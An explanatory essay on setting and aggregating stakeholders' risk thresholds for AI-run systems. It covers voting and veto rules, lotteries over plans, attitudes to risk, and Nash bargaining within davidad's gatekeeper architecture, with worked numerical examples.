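A drone service can satisfy very different thresholds at once by avoiding the gardens of its most cautious neighbours. Each person can also raise her own threshold, or waive it for a particular plan, without making anyone else less safe.

A shared threshold ε is one number for the whole plan, such as a limit on the chance that anyone suffers a violation. People who disagree about it disagree about how safe everyone should be. The checker can apply only one value of ε, so some of them won't get the value they wanted.

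If an AI system controls a dam whose failure would flood every house in the valley, all the residents face the same risk. To respect everyone's threshold, the operator must keep that risk below the lowest one. The most cautious resident then sets the limit for the whole valley, unless she agrees to a higher risk or the operator moves her out of the flood zone.

### Counting answers

Suppose a village of 100 adults has to set a limit on the yearly probability of a leak from a chemical works that an AI system will run. Ten of them live next to the works, and a leak would hurt them most. The villagers' answers are:

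| Highest limit a villager accepts | Villagers who give this answer | Villagers who accept this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 (next to the works) | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 35 | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 25 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 |

The last column assumes that everyone also accepts any limit stricter than their own answer.

If the strictest answer sets the limit, that limit is 1 in a million, and the ten neighbours get all the protection they asked for. But any one villager can block a laxer limit, and the owner of a rival works can stop the project by answering "zero".

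The median answer is 1 in 10,000, the highest limit that at least half the village accepts. It would take 51 villagers to block it. The ten neighbours would face a limit 100 times higher than they tolerate, and the median would be the same even if they had answered 1 in a billion. Extreme answers can't easily distort the median because it doesn't depend on how extreme they are, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect how much is at stake for the people who give them.

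A village could instead require approval by a fixed share, such as two-thirds. The limit would then be 1 in 100,000, and any 34 villagers could block a laxer one. The ten neighbours still couldn't block anything by themselves. To let them, the village would have to require 91% approval, which would let any other ten villagers do the same.

Whether people gain by misreporting depends on what the village asks them. Suppose it asks each villager for the limit she likes best, and she is happier the closer the result is to that limit. Then nobody gains by lying under any of these rules. If a villager wants a stricter limit than the result, giving an even stricter answer won't lower the result, and giving a more lenient one could only raise it.

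However, the table records the highest limit each villager would accept, and someone who would accept 1 in 10,000 may much prefer 1 in a million. She has a reason to claim that 1 in a million is the most she would accept. If 11 of the 60 villagers who accept 1 in 10,000 made that claim, the median would fall to 1 in 100,000. A village that wants honest answers should ask for people's favourite limits, although it would then learn less about which other limits they would accept.

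A headcount also gives the ten neighbours no more say than people at the far end of the village. If each neighbour's answer counted five times, only 90 of 140 votes would be for accepting 1 in 100,000. That is less than two-thirds, so the limit would fall to 1 in a million. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want such weights to be set by a democratic body, such as a council advised by experts. Setting the weights is therefore also a matter of who has the authority to choose the rule.

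### Vetoes in proportion to a group's size

ARIA's programme funded research on combining people's safety preferences, including a theory of collective consent. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should permit when its members disagree. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones she accepts. A voting rule then returns a list of permitted options, which may contain every option or none, and a later process such as bargaining picks one from the list.

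They give three reasons for withholding consent from an option:

- Too few people accept it.
- It comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
- A clearly better option is available, such as one that everyone accepts.

Approving a plan when a fixed share of stakeholders accept it deals with the lack of support. Dong and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions such as treating all voters alike, this is the only kind of rule that judges each option independently of the others. A gatekeeper that checks one plan at a time would therefore have to start comparing each plan with the others on a list to give a minority more protection than a headcount does.

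Their rule for protecting minorities is the Disapproval Veto Core, adapted from work by the economist Hervé Moulin in the early 1980s. Out of n voters, a group S can block an option c if no member of S accepts c and:

share of all options that every member of S prefers to c > 1 − |S|/n

Here |S| is the number of people in the group. A group with a fifth of the voters can block options in roughly the worst fifth of its ranking if its members agree on which options are worse.

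Suppose the village must also choose among ten routes for lorries carrying chemicals to the works. One route runs past a terrace where 11 of the 100 villagers live. All 11 reject it and rank it last, while the other 89 accept it. Both the median and a two-thirds rule would allow this route. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, the 11 residents can block it, because they prefer the other nine routes, which are 90% of the options, and 0.90 is greater than 1 − 0.11 = 0.89.

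Oddly, adding people who object to an option can make it permissible under this rule. Suppose 11 more people move to the village. They also reject the terrace route but rank a different one last. The terrace residents are now 11 of 111 voters, so they need to prefer more than 90.1% of the options, and they can no longer block the route. The two groups can't block it together either, because they agree on only eight better routes, so the route becomes permissible.

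The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoids this by comparing the group with the number of people who accept the option instead of with the whole electorate. The group can block c if none of its members accepts c and:

|S| / (number of voters who accept c) > 1 − share of all options that every member of S prefers to c

For the terrace, 11/89 is about 0.12, which exceeds 0.10. The newcomers do not change this, because 89 people still accept the route. The rule also ensures that at least half the voters accept every permitted option. Small groups gain only a little power compared with the original rule. Ten voters out of 100 can be sure of blocking about 11% of the options instead of 10%, while 40 voters can be sure of blocking about 67% instead of 40%.

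The village's choice of a limit for leaks comes out as follows:

| Rule | Highest limit allowed | Objectors needed to block 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest answer wins | 1 in a million | 1 |
| Two-thirds approval | 1 in 100,000 | 34 |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | 1 in 100,000 | 38 |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | 51 |
| Disapproval Veto Core | 1 in 10,000 | 61 |

Proportional vetoes do little for the ten neighbours here, because 90 villagers already reject the limit the neighbours like least, 1 in 100. Such vetoes help a minority when the options burden different people, as the lorry routes do, but when the options are limits on a single scale, all the objectors rank the unacceptable ones in the same order. A village choosing a number might as well use two-thirds approval, which is much easier to explain, and keep proportional vetoes for choosing among plans.

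Dong and colleagues assume that voters answer truthfully, but a group can sometimes gain by lying. The terrace residents can block only the route they rank last. If other villagers are sure to block that route, the residents do better by ranking their second-worst route last.

Whoever writes the list of options has even more room to manipulate the result. If the works' owner added ten limits laxer than 1 in 100 to the villagers' list, the Disapproval Veto Core would permit 1 in 1,000, although 75 villagers reject it. The approval-weighted version would loosen its limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. With an AI planner, an operator could easily pad the list with hundreds of near-copies of a favoured plan, more than any small group could block. An independent body should therefore settle the list before anyone votes.

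To take account of better alternatives, Dong and colleagues add a test that compares the options in pairs. If everyone accepts some option, the test removes any option that somebody rejects. All 100 villagers accept 1 in a million, so the combined rule permits only that limit, again the strictest. This result assumes that nobody finds a limit too strict. If 11 of the more tolerant villagers rejected 1 in a million because it would close the works, 1 in 100,000 would win instead, because only 10 villagers object to it. The ballot should therefore let people reject a limit for being too strict as well as for being too lax.

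### Five sets of ballots

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets. One has 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. The others contain 600 artificial elections, nine surveys from political elections, 60 cases about priorities for kidney transplants and 60 about how self-driving cars should behave.

Simple majority approval often failed to protect minorities. In 50 of the AI-answer cases and 37 of the kidney cases, it permitted an option that some group could have blocked under the Disapproval Veto Core. It never did so in the political or self-driving cases.

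The Disapproval Veto Core itself had the opposite fault. In 52 of the AI-answer cases, and in every political, kidney and self-driving case, it permitted an option that fewer than half the voters accepted. In the median political case, only 4% of voters accepted the least popular option it permitted.

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core had neither fault, as the theory guarantees, and it permitted about as many options as majority approval did. But it does not guarantee the removal of inferior options. In 175 of the AI-answer cases, there was at least one answer that everybody accepted, yet this rule and three others each permitted answers beyond those in 132 to 154 of the 175 cases.

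These results show that the faults are common in practice. They are weaker evidence about risk limits, because nobody in the datasets was asked to accept or reject a probability of harm. For the kidney and self-driving cases, Dong and colleagues used a model of each person's priorities to calculate what that person would accept.

### Mixing plans until everyone accepts

Sometimes no single plan satisfies everyone, but a random choice among several plans does. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study when this works. Each stakeholder scores every option between 0 and 1 and has a minimum acceptable score. She accepts a lottery over the options if its average score, weighted by the probabilities, reaches her minimum.

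Their example has three stakeholders and three options. The last column gives the average score for a lottery that picks option A with probability 0.25, B with 0.60 and C with 0.15.

| | A | B | C | Minimum | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Stakeholders 2 and 3 reject A, stakeholder 3 rejects B, and stakeholders 1 and 2 reject C. All of them accept the lottery. Stakeholder 1's average, for instance, is:

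0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64

A suitable lottery doesn't always exist. If two stakeholders each insist on at least a 60% chance of a different option, no lottery can satisfy both. The developer then has to find another option or add safeguards to an existing one.

Stakeholders do not have to reveal their scores. A mediator can propose a lottery and ask each person whether she accepts it. When somebody refuses, the mediator asks her about other lotteries, narrowing the range each time, to find exactly which ones she would accept. The next proposal has to suit everyone whose limits the mediator has worked out.

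In the worst case, the number of questions grows with the square of the number of stakeholders, plus a term proportional to the number of stakeholders times the number of options times the digits of precision in their scores. A version that picks stakeholders at random to question closely does better when there are many stakeholders and few options. It is expected to work out the exact limits of only a small fraction of them, though it still has to put its proposals to everyone. When stakeholders greatly outnumber options, any reliable method needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders.

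Choo and colleagues set aside strategic answers, but a stakeholder could reject lotteries she finds acceptable in the hope of getting a better one. If the goal is to find the lottery that the most people accept, rather than one that everyone accepts, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no fast general method for it is known.

Lotteries over risks can also hide a danger. Suppose an operator draws one plan for the coming year, with a 5% chance of a plan that carries a risk of 10⁻³ and a 95% chance of one that carries 10⁻⁵. The overall probability of a violation is:

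0.05 × 10⁻³ + 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ = 5.95 × 10⁻⁵

This meets a threshold of 10⁻⁴. But if the operator draws the riskier plan, people face ten times the risk that the threshold allows for the whole year. Averaging would even allow a lottery with a 1 in 12,000 chance of choosing a plan that is certain to injure somebody, if it otherwise chose the safer plan.

How often the operator draws matters. Choo and colleagues mention a deployment that sends 90% of its traffic to a capable but risky model and 10% to a more robust one. If the system draws again for every request, a regular user soon experiences something close to the average. If one draw settles the whole year, nobody faces the average once the result is known. It would therefore be safer to require every plan in a one-off lottery to meet the threshold by itself, although some would say that only people's prospects before the draw matter for fairness.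 Stakeholders could still use the lottery to share out benefits.

The model also assumes that people judge a lottery by its average. Someone who worries more about the worst draw might refuse the mixture in the example above even though its average exceeds her minimum.

### How cautious to be on someone else's behalf

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) illustrates this kind of caution with a choice between two medical treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on it. The gamble has a lower average loss, 1.8 years, but it seems reasonable to prefer the certain loss even if every year of life is equally valuable.

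The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits this. For a gamble with two outcomes, it gives:

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome and r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the value is the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², the gamble is worth −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42 years, so the certain loss of two years is better.

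People who agree on the value of every outcome still have different thresholds if they differ in r. Suppose a risk-neutral person would accept up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury for a plan's benefits. Someone who values the benefits and the injury as that person does, but has r(p) = p², would accept only about a 1 in 20,000 chance.

According to Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak thinks that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. If r is a power of p, that limit implies a threshold of about 1 in 26,000. A differently shaped curve could give more weight to small chances of disaster, but the result still suggests that reasonable caution accounts for only a small part of the ten-thousandfold spread in the village. Most of the spread probably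 comes from differences in what the villagers stand to gain or lose.

Buchak argues that when we choose for another person, we should use that person's own attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should adopt the most cautious attitude within reason, because nobody could then reasonably complain that we took too great a risk with them. On her view, learning that most people would take the gamble would not justify taking it if a sizeable minority would refuse. Applied to a common threshold, this rule comes close to choosing the strictest answer, but it excludes unreasonable answers such as zero. More recently, Buchak (2026) has argued for a single framework that covers both known and unknown attitudes and links taking a risk for one person to dividing benefits and burdens among several.

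The case for defaulting to caution is incomplete. A patient who misses a cure because someone was too careful for her also has a complaint, and *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* points out that Buchak's original argument doesn't explain why this complaint counts for less. The same survey reports Hecht's objection that a gamble can be justified if it gives a vulnerable person a chance of reaching a minimally decent life.

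Philosophers also disagree about whether to defer to people's attitudes to risk when we know them. Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more careful with other people than they would be with themselves. The answer may depend on what an attitude to risk is. If it is only a habit in how someone pursues her goals, like always taking the left of two identical lettuces, ignoring it seems to wrong nobody. But if she values some chances for their own sake, ignoring her attitude deprives her of something she cares about. The case for deference is stronger when the risk is to her own body, because her consent can determine whether an intrusion is a violation.

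A further difficulty arises when one choice affects several people. Mogensen describes a draw with 100 numbered tickets and two ways of paying Afryea and Beom-seok, in millions of dollars:

| Ticket drawn | Gamble E: Afryea, Beom-seok | Gamble F: Afryea, Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 90–99 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| 100 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Afryea and Beom-seok are equally rich, value money alike and share a cautious attitude that makes each prefer F. Yet whichever ticket comes up, E and F pay the same two amounts and differ at most in who gets which. A planner who first values each person's gamble and then adds up the results will choose F, but one who first adds up everyone's welfare for each ticket and then applies caution to the totals will be indifferent between E and F.

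Mogensen thinks respect for people's attitudes favours F, but Buchak's principle covers only choices for one individual and doesn't settle the matter. Someone setting a common threshold must similarly choose whether to be cautious about each person's risk or about the total number of victims.

Buchak also uses her principle to argue for giving extra weight to the worse off, by asking what cautious people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* objects that this method sometimes recommends options that everyone would rationally reject, or that are sure to produce a worse distribution, when outcomes are uncertain. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects the assumption that people in that position should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone.

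Scharding's proposed rule would permit a public risk if someone with the population's average attitude to risk would accept it. It resembles the median rule in the village and has the same drawback for people who are much more cautious than average.

### Whose caution should a machine adopt?

An AI system may face the same kind of choice thousands of times, which changes the argument for caution. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team is certain to save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma considers that choice neither irrational nor immoral.

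A designer decides how the system will act every time it faces this choice. If the choice comes up 100 times, always taking the certain option saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. At this scale, insisting on the certain option looks unreasonable.

In Thoma's other case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person, and changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. But over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes kills about 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

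So the right attitude to risk depends on whom the machine represents. Thoma argues that a machine representing its user should be able to share the user's caution, perhaps through an adjustable setting, while one representing the designer or regulator should be risk-neutral in each decision. Both answers have drawbacks. Cautious cars would almost certainly kill more people overall. Risk-neutral cars would sometimes do things that their owners would reject even after careful thought, and would give companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make.

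Thoma's calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, which may not hold for many copies of one AI system. If all 100 rescues depended on a single unknown, such as whether one type of helicopter can fly in a storm, always gambling would be equally likely to save 300 people or nobody. A regulator could then have good reason to be cautious too. Before approving a risk-neutral system, it should ask how likely the copies are to fail together.

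The argument for respecting the user's attitude also does not apply easily to people outside the car, because the stumbling person and the two people in the other car have not agreed to the owner's settings. An owner should be free to set a stricter limit on the risk to her own life, but no setting should let her raise anyone else's risk above the common threshold.

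## How does the threshold trade off against the bargained benefits of a plan?

In davidad's proposed architecture, stakeholders bargain over the plans that meet a common threshold. A tighter threshold leaves fewer plans and may exclude the most useful ones. How much each stakeholder loses depends on the bargaining rule and on what happens if they fail to agree.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect from a deal that they could strike in many different ways. He described each person's wishes with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The person prefers outcomes with higher numbers and values a lottery at its average. What each person gets without a deal is the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal with the highest product of gains over that point:

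(A's utility with the deal − A's utility without it) × (B's utility with the deal − B's utility without it)

Nash showed that, if the two may also draw lots between deals, only this rule meets four conditions:

- No other available deal is better for both people.
- If their situations are mirror images, they gain equally.
- Changing the units of either person's utility does not change the deal.
- If they would choose a deal from a long list, they would also choose it from any shorter list that still contains it.

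Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying the parties' gains is safer than adding them. If we double all of one party's utilities, every product doubles and the same deal still has the highest product, but a different deal might now have the highest sum. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack swap belongings. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, and no other swap has a product above 60. We can't conclude that Bill did better, because we don't know how his units compare with Jack's.

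*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) presents two other rules alongside Nash's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible. The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two gains, which makes sense only if both gains are measured in the same unit.

### Four plans and four thresholds

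Suppose an AI system will run driverless lorries on a mountain road for a year. Stakeholder A is a parcel company and B is a group of fruit growers. If they can't agree, the lorries stay parked and neither gains anything. A violation is a lorry hitting someone who lives beside the road. Neither A nor B lives there, so their gains leave out the cost of a violation. The system has four plans, which differ in speed:

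| Speed | Probability of violation | A's gain | B's gain | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 km/h | 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 40 km/h | 10⁻⁴ | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 50 km/h | 10⁻³ | 9 | 5 | 45 |

The gatekeeper removes every plan whose probability of violation is above ε, and a bargaining solver picks the plan with the highest product from the rest. With ε at 10⁻⁶, only the 20 km/h plan passes. Each time ε is raised tenfold, one more plan passes and has the highest product, so the lorries go 10 km/h faster. davidad's solver may also draw lots between plans, using random numbers that anyone can verify, but here no lottery among the passing plans would have a higher product than the best single plan.

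Each loosening of the threshold ε up to 10⁻⁴ benefits both A and B. Loosening it further to 10⁻³ raises A's gain from 5 to 9 but cuts B's from 6 to 5, because some of the fruit bruises at 50 km/h. A therefore does best with ε at 10⁻³ and B with ε at 10⁻⁴, even if neither cares about the people beside the road. Whoever sets the threshold also divides the benefits, so both parties have a reason to present a commercial preference as a view about safety.

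The solver always picks the riskiest plan that meets the limit ε, because plans score no higher for staying further below it. Whoever sets ε should expect the system to run at about that level of risk.

Under Nash's rule, a threshold changes the result only if it removes the plan that would otherwise have won. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, removing a losing plan can also change the result. A solver that must pick a single plan can apply this rule by calculating each party's gain as a fraction of its maximum possible gain, then choosing the plan whose smaller fraction is largest. Suppose there is also a fruit-only plan with gains of 0 for A and 10 for B, a violation probability of 10⁻², and a threshold of 10⁻³. If the gatekeeper removes this plan before the solver calculates the maximums, B's maximum is 6. The 50 km/h plan then wins because it gives A its full maximum and B 5/6 of its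 own. If the solver calculates the maximums first, B's is 10. The smaller fraction is then 5/10 at 50 km/h and 5/9 at 40 km/h, so the slower plan wins. A specification that uses this rule must therefore fix the order of these two steps.

### What boundaries add to bargaining

The disagreement point in the lorry example is zero for both parties because each can walk away and carry on as before. Nash similarly assumed in his model that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

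Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that boundaries are a missing concept in bargaining theory, because the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if talks fail, can stay constant only if something protects it. In practice, that outcome often depends on what happens during the talks. If someone threatens you in a business meeting, for example, you may go to the police instead of just going home. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, had already extended his theory to situations involving threats.

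A threat can change which plan wins. Suppose the growers can block A's depot if the talks fail, which would cost A 20 units. A's gain over disagreement is then 25 at 40 km/h and 29 at 50 km/h. With ε at 10⁻³, the products are:

- 40 km/h: 25 × 6 = 150
- 50 km/h: 29 × 5 = 145

The solver now picks 40 km/h, which the growers prefer, and they never have to carry out the threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who described such outcomes as "to each according to his threat advantage".

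Critch proposes using boundaries to choose the disagreement point. He would first look for a physical barrier behind which each party can live on its own resources. If there is none, he would look for a social convention that protects the parties from each other. Failing that, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed, before knowing which position each would occupy, to respect each other's boundaries. In the lorry example, an enforced law against blocking depots restores the disagreement point to zero, and 50 km/h is again the speed chosen.

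The moral philosopher David Gauthier had a similar idea earlier, arguing in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people should start bargaining from positions they reached without making anyone else worse off. Critch also suggests that skins, fences and firewalls could mark those positions physically. He presents this as a research idea and gives no formula for turning a boundary into a disagreement point.

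Protection from threats also doesn't make the parties equal. If the growers would go bankrupt without the lorries, they may accept almost any terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the fine line between forcing someone to agree by violence and getting her to agree because she faces poverty. In davidad's architecture, the stakeholders would receive two reports before a vote on whether to go ahead, one on the plan and one on where the world is heading without it. The second report might reveal such pressure without removing it.

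### A party with nothing to gain

Another party, C, lives beside the road and sends no goods on it. C gains nothing from any plan but bears the risk of all of them.

If C is a full party to the bargain, no deal is acceptable to all three, because every plan leaves C slightly worse off than no plan, and the lorries don't run. If C is left out, the solver gives no weight to C's risk. Both results are unattractive, and the Nash product offers no compromise between them.

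Contractarians, who derive morality from what self-interested people would agree to, face the same problem. In their theories, people have a place in the bargain if they can contribute to cooperation or threaten to disrupt it. Critics object that this may leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. Gauthier's starting condition gives C some protection because it rules out gaining by making others worse off. But if exposing C to any risk counts as making C worse off, the condition again requires a threshold of zero.

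davidad would add a guaranteed minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. That would help C if the lorries ruined C's business, but it wouldn't limit the chance of being hit. When A and B bargain without C, only the threshold does that.

B and C both prefer 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, but if one unit is worth the same to A and B, A can pay B 2 units to accept 50 km/h. A and B then gain 7 each, whereas an equal split at 40 km/h would give each 5.5. C's protection shouldn't depend on A and B disagreeing, because once they can make such payments, both want the looser threshold and only C opposes it.

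### The price hidden in a threshold

A regulator who sets a threshold also puts an implicit price on a violation. Suppose that A's and B's gains are both in thousands of pounds, so that we can add them. Loosening ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ raises the total gain from 11 to 14 and adds 0.0009 to the probability of a violation. The change is worthwhile only if:

3 > 0.0009 × cost of a violation

That requires a violation to cost less than about 3,300 units, or £3.3 million. A regulator who weighed only totals and kept ε at 10⁻⁴ would be valuing avoiding a violation at more than that, over three times the £1 million that HSE used in 2001 for preventing a death.

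The same calculation for every step gives the range of costs at which each threshold would be the best choice:

| Threshold | Total gain | Best if a violation costs (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lorries parked) | 0 | More than 4,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 333,000 to 4,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 7 | 44,000 to 333,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 11 | 3,300 to 44,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 14 | Less than 3,300 |

These figures let a regulator compare thresholds in different fields. Suppose the limit for a hospital's pumps allows a plan that is worthwhile only if a violation costs less than £300,000, while the limit for lorries rules out benefits of £3.3 million per violation. If the harms are equally serious, tightening the hospital's limit and loosening the lorries' could produce larger benefits with the same expected number of violations. This would also shift risk from patients to people beside the road, who might reasonably object.

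The weight that a threshold implicitly gives to a violation depends on having a common unit for A's and B's gains. If one of A's units were worth only a tenth of one of B's, the Nash solution at each threshold would not change. But loosening ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ would then reduce the total gain from 6.5 to 5.9 of B's units, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if violations did no harm.

In the comments on Critch's post, John Wentworth argues that money can serve as the common unit if the sums are small enough that utility rises roughly in line with them. Daniel Kokotajlo replies that the sums are too large in the cases that matter most. Money is probably adequate for a year of lorry deliveries, but not for a plan that could transform an economy. Kolly and Segerie list how to measure each stakeholder's gains and losses among the unsolved problems of davidad's plan.

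*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) offers a way to choose a plan without putting different people's utilities on a common scale. The method takes each person's ranking of the possible policies and measures what share of them the person ranks above or below a given policy. This makes it possible to use voting methods such as approval voting and proportional vetoes on an enormous range of policies. Rankings alone don't show how much benefit would justify a given risk, so someone would still have to set the threshold separately.

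### A limit, a price or both

A regulator could replace the threshold with an explicit price on violations. The solver would subtract the expected cost of violations from each plan's total gain and choose the plan with the highest result. A third option is to keep a ceiling on the probability and also charge for risk below it. This resembles the British duty to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

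| Price of a violation (units) | Price alone | Threshold of 10⁻⁴ alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 km/h | 40 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 10,000 | 40 km/h | 40 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 100,000 | 30 km/h | 40 km/h | 30 km/h |

Combining a price with a threshold deals with the faults of using either alone. If there is only a price, C's safety depends on how much money A and B can make, because a large enough profit justifies any risk to C. A threshold on its own leaves the lorries running at 40 km/h even if a violation costs 100,000 units. Slowing to 30 km/h would then cost 4 units and avoid 9 units of expected harm.

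Critics can object that, under a fixed threshold, risk just below the line is free and risk just above it is beyond price. The problem is easy to produce with numbers. Suppose ε is 10⁻⁴ and A and B would split the gains from these plans equally:

| Plan | Probability of violation | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.000001 | 10.99 |
| Borderline | 0.000099 | 11 |
| Lucrative | 0.000101 | 1,011 |

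The solver picks the borderline plan. Compared with the cautious plan, it gains 0.01 units of benefit and adds 0.000098 to the probability of a violation, which is worthwhile only if a violation does less than about 100 units of harm. The gatekeeper has also ruled out the lucrative plan, giving up 1,000 units to avoid 0.000002 of probability. That makes sense only if a violation does more than 500 million units of harm. No single estimate of the harm could justify both choices.

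A threshold between 0.000099 and 0.000101 looks more arbitrary if the errors in any world model make the two probabilities impossible to tell apart. A developer might get the lucrative plan approved by finding a tighter proof, without making anyone safer.

The better argument for a fixed threshold is that people can check it and operators find it hard to argue their way around it. davidad points out that laws draw increasingly formal lines around what counts as definitely bad, and that they seem to have done much to reduce bad things. To weigh benefits case by case, a gatekeeper would also need estimates of those benefits. The operator seeking approval would usually supply them, and would tend to forecast more profit if doing so could justify more risk.

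The objection therefore defeats a threshold used alone, but not a ceiling combined with a penalty for risk below it. Once the penalty for a violation exceeds about 100 units, the cautious plan scores higher than the borderline one. The ceiling still rules out the lucrative plan, and sometimes that will be a real loss. The body that set the ceiling could publicly grant an exception and give its reasons, which seems safer than letting a solver make exceptions automatically.

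### How caution changes a person's share

The parties' attitudes to risk also affect how they divide the benefits. In a standard example that Garrido-Merchán works through, two people divide a pie of size 1. One is risk-neutral, and her utility is her share, x. The other is risk-averse, and his utility is √(1 − x). The Nash solution maximises the product x√(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so the risk-neutral person gets 2/3 of the pie and the risk-averse person gets 1/3.

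The cautious person does badly because a small slice already gives him much of the utility he could hope for, so he would rather settle for it than risk ending up with nothing. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule he still gets only about 38%. Neither rule depends on the units of utility, because dividing each gain by its maximum cancels them. The units therefore can't explain the difference between the rules, though Garrido-Merchán attributes it to them.

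This result applies to deals whose outcomes are certain. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that caution can help a bargainer when a deal might leave her worse off than no deal, because the others may have to offer her better terms to get her to agree.

Suppose two people share 12 units from a plan that also gives one of them, Beth, a 10% chance of an accident costing 20 units. If Beth is neutral about risk, she needs a share of at least 2 to cover the average loss. With y as her share, the Nash solution maximises (12 − y)(y − 2), so she gets 7. Now suppose she is cautious and gives every unit below her starting point three times the weight. Her utility becomes:

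0.9y + 0.1 × 3 × (y − 20) = 1.2y − 6

She now needs at least 5 to take part, and the Nash solution gives her 8.5. Her caution has raised her share by 1.5 units.

An AI plan can combine both effects because it has benefits to divide and might injure one of the parties. A strict threshold reduces the danger to a cautious party, but it also weakens her claim to extra benefits for facing that danger. She may end up safer but with a smaller share, closer to the result for the pie. C gets no bargaining advantage from caution because C doesn't take part in the bargaining.

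### Calculating the trade-off curve

Before choosing ε, people would want to know what benefits each value allows. A curve called a Pareto frontier shows this. It consists of the plans that nobody can improve in one respect, such as safety, without making them worse in another, such as one party's gain.

An engineer can trace the curve by setting a penalty for violations, finding the best plan under that penalty and repeating this with other penalties. In the lorry example, penalties of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 units yield all four plans. But this method can miss plans. If the total gain at 30 km/h were 4.2 instead of 7, either 20 or 40 km/h would beat it at every penalty, even though 30 km/h would still be the best plan with ε at 10⁻⁵. The engineer would find that plan by instead fixing a threshold, finding the best plan that meets it and repeating this for other thresholds.

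For a finite world model, a computer can find the exact policy that gives the highest total gain under a threshold. Each policy determines how often the system will be in each state and take each action. The expected gains and the probability of a violation are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so this is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves well. For models too large for this method, multi-objective reinforcement learning trains policies that strike different balances between the goals. Garrido-Merchán notes that these methods approximate the same frontier that the parties in a bargain choose from.

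Dalrymple's October 2024 call for proposals asked for methods that explore this frontier by learning from recorded data and then find the bargaining solution in a reasonable number of steps. It cited earlier research that might help but gave no trade-off curve for a real system.

A learned curve shows estimated risks, but a plan must have a proven risk bound to pass the gatekeeper. Suppose the 40 km/h plan has a true risk of 10⁻⁴, but the best available certificate proves only that the risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁴. If ε is 10⁻⁴, the gatekeeper rejects the plan, the lorries run at 30 km/h and the total gain falls from 11 to 7. A tighter proof would recover those 4 units without any change to the 40 km/h plan. People who see only the certified curve may blame the threshold for losses that come from weak proofs. The backup controller in Dalrymple's thesis would limit such losses, because the system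 would give up performance only when it couldn't verify its main plan.

### Should the parties bargain over the threshold itself?

If A and B may choose ε as part of their deal, they will pick the 50 km/h plan, which has the highest product of the four, and set ε at 10⁻³ to allow it. They would have chosen the same plan with no threshold. A limit that A and B can change by agreement doesn't restrain them, so it can't protect C.

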